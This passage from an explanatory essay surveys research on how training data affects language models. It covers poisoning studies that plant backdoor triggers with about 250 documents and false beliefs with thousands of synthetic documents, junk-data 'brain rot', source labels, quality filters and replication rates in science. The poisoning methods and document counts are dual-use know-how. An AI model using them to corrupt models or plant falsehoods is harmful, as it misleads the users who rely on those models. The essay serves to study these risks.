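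Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether planting a trigger takes a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data. A trigger is a phrase that makes a corrupted model behave abnormally, in this case by producing gibberish, while the model behaves normally without it. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Planting 250 documents worked in models of every size, but 100 were too few.

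Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so a twentyfold drop in their share made no difference. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second kind of trigger and in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the second trigger.

The finding doesn't show that 250 web pages could give a model a false belief about eggs. A trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so however large the corpus becomes, only the planted documents show what follows the phrase. In the drug example above, the equivalent would be a drug with no accurate text about it. A larger corpus normally contains more accurate text about eggs, so it would probably take more false pages to outweigh that text. The finding might apply to a subject so obscure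 that collecting more text adds almost nothing about it, but Souly and colleagues did not test false claims.

### How firmly a model holds a false claim

A model could repeat a false claim when asked about it directly but ignore it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "belief depth": whether the model applies the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether the claim resembles true ones in the model's internal activity.

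For each of 24 false claims, the researchers used a language model to write 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that all treated the claim as true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and continued training Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on the mix.

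The resulting models applied most of the claims in tasks that did not mention them. For example, when asked to write software for a smart oven, a model that had learned the cake claim might set the wrong temperature. The models also kept to most of the claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told them that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, but this had only a small effect. Four rounds of argument with another model did not usually change their answers either.

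Longer reasoning made almost no difference in tests with Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason step by step before answering, even with a limit of about 1,200 reasoning tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

Claims that Slocum and colleagues put in the prompt, without any training, were much less robust. Models used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to make such claims more robust by training models on documents that agreed with whatever facts the prompt listed. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the claims more easily when challenged than claims learned from documents without such a prompt. A falsehood that a chatbot finds through retrieval may therefore be easier to correct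 than one it learned in training. Neither paper tested this with real search results, though, and a user would still have to know enough to object.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents and found that the false claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked as well as using a large one. These amounts are close to the 2,000 articles in Alber and colleagues' smallest successful test, but Slocum and colleagues' false documents made up half of the documents in a short final stage of training, while Alber and colleagues mixed theirs thinly into all of the pretraining data.

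When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents to fit the false story more closely and state it more directly, the documents taught the model the claim much more effectively. Making them more realistic helped far less, and replacing fictional institutions with real, respected ones made no difference. These results fit Krestnikov's finding that models learn coherent errors more readily than random ones.

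### Claims that contradict little else

A false claim should be easier to plant if little of the model's other training text contradicts it. Slocum and colleagues' experiments give some evidence on this, because they sorted their claims into four groups by how plausible the claims were likely to be for the model:

| Kind of false claim | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
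| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some training text, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Scientific knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Models generally adopted the first three kinds and kept them when challenged. Blatant falsehoods needed more documents and were less robust. For example, a model trained on the gravity claim used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

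How well the model learned a false claim also depended on the probability it assigned to the claim before training. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the original model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false answer. Across the 24 claims, that probability predicted most of their measures of success with an r² of nearly 0.6, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted them less well.

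The models' internal activity showed a similar pattern. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, then trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. It recognised most of the planted falsehoods as false, but missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. By this measure, false claims that conflicted with little else were indistinguishable from what the model had learned normally.

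These results support the idea, but they don't isolate the effect of contradiction. The claims that involved the least contradiction were also the most plausible, so either property could explain why the models adopted them. For the most recent events, some of the apparent success predated training. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the original model already treated it as likely that these events had not happened, which was the false version used in training.

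None of the 24 groups of documents was designed to represent an unsettled scientific question. On such a question, a model may already assign a fair amount of probability to the wrong answer, which should make that answer easier to train into it. But a famous dispute, such as the one over eggs, has produced a lot of text on both sides, and a new false claim would have to compete with all of it. Models are probably more vulnerable to a plausible claim about a rarely studied supplement, because few documents contradict it and nobody has run the trial that could refute it.

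### A disease described in four documents

Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye disease called "bixonimania". It is an extreme example of a claim that no other text contradicts, because the word did not exist before her team posted about it. Chatbots repeated the claim so soon afterwards that they had probably looked it up rather than learned it in training.

The number of documents also suggests retrieval rather than training, since the team posted only four. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 planted documents failed to create a trigger, and Slocum and colleagues needed thousands to teach a model their claims. Neither experiment measured how many documents it takes to teach a model the name of a new disease, but four would be remarkably few, whereas a search engine needs only one page that matches the question.

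The later answers are harder to explain. Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026. According to an excerpt in Library Learning Space (2026), people who typed symptoms such as sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids into a range of popular chatbots over the previous 18 months might have received the answer "bixonimania". Smithsonian Magazine names ChatGPT as one of these chatbots. The error could therefore reach people who had never heard of the disease and were looking for a diagnosis.

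By late 2024, when that period began, developers had had more time to collect the posts and any pages that discussed them, so some of the later answers could have come from training. One could test this by asking the same model about the symptoms with search switched off. If it still suggested bixonimania, it must have learned the name in training.

### Junk that isn't false

Text can also harm a model without teaching it anything false. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, introduced above, tested this with posts from Twitter/X, using two definitions of junk that pick out different posts. Under the first, a post is junk if it is short (fewer than 30 tokens) and popular (more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes). The comparison group was long posts that nobody had reacted to. Under the second, a post is junk if its content is poor, for example because it uses clickbait or makes exaggerated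 claims. GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts for this second definition and agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

The researchers continued the training of four existing models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or comparison posts. They then gave every model a short round of instruction training. For one of the four, Llama 3 8B, they also tried mixtures of the two kinds of post. The table shows its scores out of 100 on *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*'s tests of science questions, which the model answered with step-by-step reasoning, and of finding and using information in long texts:

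| Junk in the mixture | Reasoning, short and popular junk | Long texts, short and popular junk | Reasoning, poor-content junk | Long texts, poor-content junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Without any of the posts, the model scored 77.2 on reasoning and 93.9 on long texts. Short, popular posts did more damage as their share increased. Posts with poor content did almost no damage until they made up the entire mixture, so replacing a fifth of them with better posts was enough to protect the model.

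Across the four models, both kinds of junk lowered reasoning and long-text scores by a Hedges' g of more than 0.3. Hedges' g is the difference between the junk and comparison groups' average scores, divided by how much scores vary, here from model to model. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The estimates are rough because they come from only four models.

The short, popular posts differed from the comparison posts in both length and popularity, so the researchers tested the two separately on Llama 3 8B. Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points, and selecting by length alone lowered it by 10.0. Length had the larger effect on the long-text tests. Shortness alone therefore can't explain the results, but it isn't clear why popularity should matter when the training text doesn't include the number of likes.

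The paper also reports changes in safety and personality, which are harder to interpret. On a questionnaire that measures psychopathic tendencies, Llama 3 8B scored 2.2 before the experiment, 75.7 after training on short, popular junk, 39.7 after training on the comparison posts, and 29.4 after training on an equal mixture of the two. The score rose about half as much after training on the supposedly harmless comparison posts as it did after training on junk, and it did not rise steadily with the amount of junk.

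Most of the damage was lost ability. When the researchers sorted the reasoning errors into types, they found that the model had often answered without reasoning at all, including in 84% of the failures after training on short, popular junk. Factual errors were a separate category. Some of the posts with poor content contained conspiracy theories or misinformation, but the researchers did not test whether the models had learned those claims. Neither a drop in exam scores, as here, nor unchanged scores, as in Alber and colleagues' experiment, can show whether a model has acquired false beliefs.

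Further training reversed only part of the decline. The researchers trained the Llama model on 50,000 examples of instructions with good responses, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. This narrowed the gap between its reasoning score and the original model's from 20.0 points to 17.3, and the gap in long-text performance from about 23 points to 9. Additional training on clean web text helped less than the instruction examples, though the researchers used at most 2.4 million tokens of it, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

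The order of training probably matters here. These models were trained only on tweets for three passes through the data, shortly before the tests. Most junk in a commercial model's pretraining text is mixed with much other material from the start. Mohri and colleagues mixed their text that way, and sufficiently large models predicted text better when the junk was left in.

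## Can models or their developers tell good sources from bad ones?

Most people trust a Wikipedia article more than an anonymous post on the message board 4chan. Language models usually learn without information about a text's source, because developers remove each page's web address, author and date before training. If a model could still work out which text to rely on, the falsehoods in its training data might do little harm. Developers can also sort the text themselves, by labelling pages or leaving out the worst ones. Both approaches need some visible feature that distinguishes good text from bad, and in a field with weak evidence there may not be one.

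### Learning which source to rely on

A model can learn to absorb more from one source than from another without anyone telling it which is better. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random strings of letters, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". In the first of two training stages, the model was trained on questions and answers about these aliases, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". It was also trained on definitions, each of which linked an alias to a name and began with one of two tags, themselves random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data, while those with the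 second tag never did. A definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers about "abc" described someone who lived in the UK. No document explained the tags, and each definition and question was a separate document, so the model could learn the difference only by connecting information across documents.

The second stage contained definitions of new aliases but no questions or answers, so treating the tags differently no longer helped the model predict its training text. Yet the model still answered more questions correctly about new aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from new text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but statistically significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

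The researchers then made the tags less reliable. When each tag came before a correct definition half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether the definition agreed with the questions and answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though other training documents contradicted the false ones. A model that learned to rely on a good journal might therefore pick up the journal's occasional mistakes more easily than a blog's correction of them.

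Nobody has fully explained the effect. Each training document pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, the push from a definition with the reliable tag was closer to the push that would improve answers to the matching questions, so learning the definition also improved the answers. They don't know what causes this alignment. *Out-of-Context Abduction*, a 2025 paper, offers a different account, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain the facts it has seen, but it doesn't settle the mechanism either.

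The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with size, so it could matter more in today's much larger models. But all of the data was artificial, and on the direct questions about names, the model unexpectedly did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. It may have learned mainly to discount the bad source.

The larger difficulty is that a source counted as reliable here if it agreed with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a conspiracy theory or a common misunderstanding could gain credibility this way, because plenty of other text seems to support it. If a hundred nutrition papers repeat one faulty study, the journal that published the study will look reliable because the other papers agree with it.

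### Saving room for useful facts

Junk text can also crowd out useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store by training them on biographies of invented people, including details such as birth date, university and employer. Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

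Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven eighths of the training text junk, using biographies of other people. These came from a pool of 100 million, so the model saw each one too rarely to learn much from it. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but the amount of useful knowledge it could store fell by a factor of up to 20. With more repetition, the loss relative to 100 viewings without junk shrank to a factor of 3 after 300 viewings, 1.5 after 600 and 1.3 after 1,000. The run with 1,000 viewings took 80 times as much training as the one without junk.

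When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special symbol at the start of every useful biography, junk data reduced the knowledge the model stored by only a factor of 2 after it had seen each biography 100 times, and did not reduce it at all after 300. The model was not told what the symbol meant. Marking the junk instead also worked. The researchers suggest that developers could get the same benefit by putting each page's web address, such as wikipedia.org, in front of its text.

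The useful biographies were no truer than the junk, though. They differed only in how often they appeared, so the marker directed the model towards facts that its training text repeated, whether or not they were true. In another version, the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people and did not reduce the room for useful facts. A popular myth, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, should also take up very little room, but it does harm because the model learns it.

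### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) have since tested source labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same text without labels. The unlabelled model needed 50% more text to reach the same average.

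The labels worked just as well when Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a meaningless string, so the labels apparently helped by showing which pages belonged together. Gao's team suggests that the model may learn which groups of pages are most useful and give them priority, as Allen-Zhu and Li proposed, or it may organise its knowledge better without learning which groups are good.

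One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the model trained on 50% more text without labels reached 37.8%. Most of the gain could therefore reflect better learning in general rather than a specific ability to avoid falsehoods. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

They also put web addresses in front of test questions. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia website and 53.6% with 4chan's. The model had evidently linked addresses to kinds of text. This may have nothing to do with reliability, since a trivia website is full of questions followed by short answers, which is also the format of the test.

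Later experiments showed a narrower benefit. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that training with full web addresses improved test scores when the prompt included five worked examples, but made little difference when it included none. They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' training schedule, perhaps because their data and testing method were different. Labelling each page with a whole-number score for educational quality didn't help.

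Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then tried more detailed labels. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on nine tests:

| Label in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Educational quality, whole number | 46.6% |
| Educational quality, finer scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7% |
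| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

Quality scores helped once they were at least ten times finer. Using both the address and the finer score worked no better than using just one. These differences are small, and the tests measure general knowledge and common sense. None of the three papers tested whether training with these labels makes a model more likely to reject a false claim from a poor source, which is the benefit that matters for inherited errors.

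Web addresses are also a poor guide to the quality of individual scientific papers. A journal's best and worst trials share a domain name, and a paper's full address doesn't help the model much, because no other page in its training data has the same address.

### Style as a clue

Even without labels, text contains clues about who wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group writers with similar habits into "personas". Encyclopedia editors and science teachers, for example, may write alike and also tend to be accurate. A model that recognises their style could predict accurate statements even on subjects where it has seen little of their writing.

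Joshi and colleagues showed that a model's internal activity while it reads a question partly predicts whether its answer will be truthful. Training a model to answer one set of questions truthfully also made it more truthful on unrelated subjects. In experiments with arithmetic, truthfulness carried over in this way only if the training data included some writers who were accurate across subjects and had something recognisable in common.

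If so, a model might favour claims written the way accurate people usually write. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on texts that made conflicting claims and found that the models preferred claims in formal text and in text with fewer spelling mistakes. They concluded that the models favoured whatever features usually accompanied claims that matched most of the data. The researchers could create or erase a preference by changing which features accompanied those claims. This resembles the result with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags, except that here the clue was already in the writing.

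The names of respected institutions seem to matter less. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues on planting false claims, neither including these names nor removing every mention of people and institutions made a difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claims on some tests, but it often made the documents vaguer too, so the loss of formality may not be the reason.

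A preference for formal writing would help guard against 4chan posts, and perhaps careless spam, but not against flawed psychology papers, which have the same formal prose, statistics and reference lists as sound ones. Fabricated research is also written in this style to pass as real.

### Weighing sources when reading

A chatbot with retrieval has a different task, because the source is often visible in the prompt and the model has to weigh it when answering. Doing this well would show that the model can, to some extent, tell better sources from worse ones, but not that it had filtered its training data in the same way.

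The evidence is mixed. The *SMeL Test* (2025) gave models documents from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources and checked whether they ignored the untrustworthy ones. No model did so consistently, and larger models were not always better than smaller ones. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave open models conflicting claims from different sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Copied errors gain weight in training in much the same way.

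A model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that separates these two failures by attributing altered answers to real news sites that outside raters have scored for reliability. An acknowledged limit of the benchmark is that a source's credibility can vary from claim to claim. For example, a newspaper may be excellent on elections but poor on diets.

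Other experiments avoid this problem by telling the model how reliable the source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma, an open Google model, followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at 20% reliability, 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%. Claude followed it 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate changed little across the three levels.

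Following a source that is right 90% of the time may be reasonable. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives the correct one, A, a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the others. Then a source that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, picks D. A and D should now be equally likely, at about 48% each. Without knowing how confident each model was beforehand, we can't say whether Gemma relied on the source too much or Claude too little.

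Mistakes are easier to identify when the source is useless. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess and should not affect the answer, and one that is never right should make its chosen option less likely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen, an open Alibaba model, on 200 pairs of questions each. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's reliability as 25% or 0%. They also moved more at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%. These results are consistent with Gemma's 1.3% above, because an option can become more probable without becoming the model's final answer.

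So models do respond to information about reliability, but unevenly, even when it is given as a single number, which real papers rarely provide.

### What quality filters select

Most developers now sort training data with a quality filter, a program that scores web pages so that the developer can discard the low-scoring ones. Having a large language model read the whole web would cost too much, so developers usually have it rate a sample and then train a small, cheap model to imitate the ratings.

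According to Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, the developers of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of filtered web pages, had Llama 3 rate more than 400,000 pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational). They then trained a simple model to predict these ratings, used it to score the remaining pages, and kept those that scored at least 3 after rounding.

DCLM, another widely used collection, uses a filter trained to distinguish examples of helpful writing from ordinary web pages. The examples included answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The developers compared filters by training models on the pages each one selected and testing the models on standard exams. A page therefore scores well if it resembles text that has improved exam results.

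Neither method checks whether a page is true. A well-organised lesson that teaches the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains could score higher than a messy forum post that debunks it. Clear writing and accuracy probably go together on average, since people who explain things carefully are often careful with facts too. But a filter that learns this pattern can't detect exceptions, such as a polished article about a weak diet study. A filter might also discard a retraction notice, which is typically short and explains little.

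Some newer collections also rewrite pages. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC (2024) combines several quality filters and has a language model rephrase some of the low-scoring pages in the style of an encyclopedia. This preserves useful facts from badly written pages. But if the original page was wrong, the rewritten version may keep the error and lose the careless style that a model could have used to detect it.

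Filtering may also bring smaller gains than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues reapplied DCLM's filter to text it had already selected and kept the top 70%, the average test score rose from 55.7% to 56.0%. This was less than the gain from adding domain names, though a second pass has less to remove than the first. Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models predicted text better when trained on unfiltered data.

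Including some bad data on purpose may even help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter versions of Olmo on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of 4chan text. The models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text at first. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity, which made it easier to suppress afterwards with less damage to their other abilities. A model trained on little toxic text may not separate it clearly from other text.

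The same might be true of bad science. A model that has read retracted papers along with the notices and criticisms could be better at recognising similar faults than one that has never seen them. Li, Chen and colleagues did not test this, and false findings are harder to recognise than toxic text. People can usually recognise an insult, so developers can collect examples of toxic and harmless text and use them to correct the model. To do the same with studies of eating an egg a day, developers would have to know which studies are wrong.

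### When sound and unsound papers look alike

Two hypothetical studies tested the memory supplement from the opening section. One had 1,200 participants, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they began. The other had 40 participants, and the researchers measured ten kinds of memory but reported only the one that improved. Both appeared in the same journal with the conclusion that the supplement "improves memory", and other papers cite them equally often.

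None of the methods above would separate the two papers. They share a domain name and a formal style, and a filter for educational quality would probably give them similar scores. Later papers agree with both, so a model that learns reliability from agreement, as Pythia did, would have no basis for favoring the larger study. The journal's name is like a tag that comes before correct and incorrect statements equally often. Pythia ignored such tags and relied on the other evidence in its training data, but in a field with weak evidence, much of that evidence may repeat the same mistake.

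Some useful markers remain. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, makes selective reporting easier to detect. However, older studies rarely have it, and researchers don't always follow their plans. Sample size also helps, because small studies are more likely to produce a striking result by chance, but a large study can still be biased. A retraction notice is the clearest warning of the three, but it covers only papers whose problems someone has found and a journal has acted on.

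These markers are also easy to lose. A paper usually gives the number of participants, but a news story or blog post may give only the conclusion. A model's training data could therefore include hundreds of descriptions of the small study, only one of which mentions its 40 participants. A retraction notice is just as easy to miss if it is on a separate page.

A developer could restore the markers by putting a line such as "preregistered, 1,200 participants, not retracted" in front of each paper and any article that reports its findings. The experiments on labels give some reason to expect this to work. Allen-Zhu and Li's models used a symbol that had no meaning at first, and Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that detailed labels worked better than coarse ones.

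But the model would still need to learn that preregistered findings deserve more weight. Pythia learned the value of its tags from about 1,000 definitions with each tag, along with five questions and answers per definition that showed whether the definition was right. In a field with weak evidence, few claims have been tested this way. If later papers repeat small studies as confidently as large ones, a label giving the sample size doesn't help predict the text that follows, so ordinary training doesn't teach the model to use it.

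Developers could use findings that other researchers have carefully retested as an answer key. They would train a model on labelled studies and the results of their retests, then give it new labelled studies without retest results and see whether it learns the preregistered findings more readily. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Work on source labels has used web addresses, topics and educational scores, which are available for billions of pages, but someone would have to collect the details of each study from papers and registries. There may also be too few careful retests to teach a model much, particularly in the fields where it would need the most help.

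## What does a literature built on weak evidence teach a model?

Careful and honest researchers can still fill a journal with false findings if they test many unlikely ideas in small studies. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the share of a field's positive findings that are true. It depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true (the prior), the chance that a study detects a real effect (its power), and the chance that a study finds an effect where there is none (the false-positive rate):

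share true = (power × prior) / [power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior)]

Researchers in most fields set the false-positive rate at 5%, meaning they call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, in studies with 40% power. They will detect 40 of the 100 real effects. They will also get positive results for 45 (5%) of the 900 false hypotheses. Only 47% of the 85 positive findings are true. In a field where half the hypotheses are true and studies have 80% power, 94% of positive findings would be true.

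The other 915 studies in the first field find no effect. Of these, 60 miss a real effect and 855 are correct, so the null results are right 93% of the time. If journals publish only the positive findings, they leave out the more reliable part of the evidence.

Ioannidis then adds a term for bias, the share of would-be null results that researchers report as positive. For example, they might test several outcomes and write up only the one that worked. If that share is 10%, our field gains 6 true findings and about 86 false ones, and only 26% of its positive findings are true.

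The inputs to this calculation are more controversial than the arithmetic. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's proof partly circular because its model discounts evidence so heavily that no study can count for more than a little. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the chance of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and is probably below half for most research other than large randomised trials, even without bias. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, whereas a real effect can be of any size.

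### Learning from 85 positive papers

Now suppose that a model's training text contains the 85 positive papers and nothing about the other 915 studies. Each hypothesis in that text has one paper in favour and none against. A frequency-matching model would confirm all 85 at any temperature, because its training text contains no other answer, and it would be right about 40 of them. It would also overestimate how often research succeeds, because only one in ten of the field's hypotheses is true but the training text includes no failures.

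Publishing the 915 null results would solve only the second problem. The model would learn that most hypotheses fail, which should make it less likely to accept new ones. But those results are about other hypotheses, so each of the 45 false claims would still have a paper supporting it and none contradicting it.

To correct a false claim, someone has to test it again. Suppose other teams repeat all 85 studies, again with 40% power. They should confirm 16 of the 40 true findings and about 2 of the 45 false ones, so a claim with two positive results is true almost nine times in ten. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue more generally in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* that replication makes a positive finding more likely to be true. They also cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only 6 of the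 166 links studied three or more times replicated consistently.

About 67 of the retests would fail. If journals reject those failed retests too, each of the 67 claims still has one positive paper in the literature. A count of positive papers is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. Three positive papers from three attempts are strong evidence, but sixty tests of a false hypothesis would also produce about three.

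### How publication bias makes errors agree

Publication bias can turn random errors into errors that all point in the same direction. Suppose the memory supplement has a tiny real effect, a correlation of 0.1 between taking it and scoring well on a memory test (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Studies of 100 people will give results scattered around 0.1, and their average will be about right. But with 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant positive results, every paper will report at least about twice the real effect, and averaging a thousand of them won't remove the error.

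The studies in this example made independent errors, which should have cancelled out if journals had published all of them. But journals published only the studies that overestimated the effect, so nothing in the training text contradicts the inflated estimate, as with Krestnikov's single false rule.

Bias within studies can have the same result even if journals publish everything. Ioannidis imagines a tumour that no nutrient affects, but which researchers have linked to all 60 nutrients they examined. Their studies report that the third of people who eat the most of each nutrient have a risk 20% to 40% higher than the third who eat the least. Since the real effect is zero, these figures measure only bias. If the bias comes from a shared flaw, such as relying on what people remember eating, larger studies will just measure it more precisely.

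*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several estimates of how much is missing from journals. Researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results in one group of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers in one sample reported a positive result, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the outcome. Publication bias probably explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

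### How often do published findings hold up?

Nobody can observe a field's prior directly, so the best evidence about real literatures comes from repeating published studies. The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)* reports its attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 well-known journals. The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims. The figure is 49.3% when each paper, rather than each claim, counts equally.

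Laboratory biology does no better. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. They had planned to repeat 193, but missing details in the original papers, unshared materials and other obstacles prevented the rest. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reports on 56 laboratories that repeated experiments using three common methods. An independent committee accepted the replications of 45 experiments as valid.

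| Project | Replicated | Size of the effect in replications |
|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural sciences (SCORE) | 49.3% of papers | Median correlation 0.10, down from 0.25 |
| Cancer biology (Errington and colleagues) | 43% of positive effects | Median 85% smaller |
| Brazilian biomedicine | 20% to 44% of experiments, depending on the criterion | Median ratio between groups 58% lower |

The smaller effects matter as much as the failures, because a model that learns from the original papers may be right that an effect exists but badly wrong about its size, as in the supplement example.

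These results don't allow a ranking of fields from strong to weak. SCORE's replication rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but with so few papers in each, chance could easily explain the differences. None of the three projects repeated the decades-long diet studies behind much nutrition advice. SCORE drew its papers at random, but which studies were repeated depended on cost and on finding a willing team, so the selection was not fully random.

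SCORE's replication rate of 49.3% is close to what our invented field would produce. Near-perfect replications of the field's 85 positive findings would confirm the 40 true ones and about one of the 45 false ones, or 48% of the total. The match is a coincidence, because many combinations of prior, power and bias lead to the same rate.

A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original claim was false. When the teams in our invented field repeated their studies with 40% power, 24 of the 67 failures involved true claims. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6%, but that figure assumes the effect is as large as the original paper reported. If the real effect is smaller, as the replications suggest, they were more likely to miss it.

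A result may also hold in one setting but not another. In 9.7% of SCORE's papers, the replication found a significant effect in a different direction or pattern from the original. If the failed replications had all tested false hypotheses, chance should have produced this in only about 1% of papers. Some of the effects may therefore be real but depend on circumstances, or some of the replications may be biased.

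SCORE's success rate also depends on the definition of success, with thirteen methods giving rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such methods on simulated data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to support a definite conclusion. Combining each original with its replication and correcting for bias gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs, but the estimated effects were much closer to the replications' than to the originals'. This suggests that many of the literature's claims are exaggerated rather than false.

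Some papers fail an easier test, in which another team reanalyses the same data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Teams that started from an article's final dataset could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles, but those that had to start from the raw data could reproduce only 28.4%. Missing data or code can cause such a failure, so it doesn't show that the reported numbers are wrong, but it does mean that neither a reader nor a model can confirm them.

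### The "null result gap"

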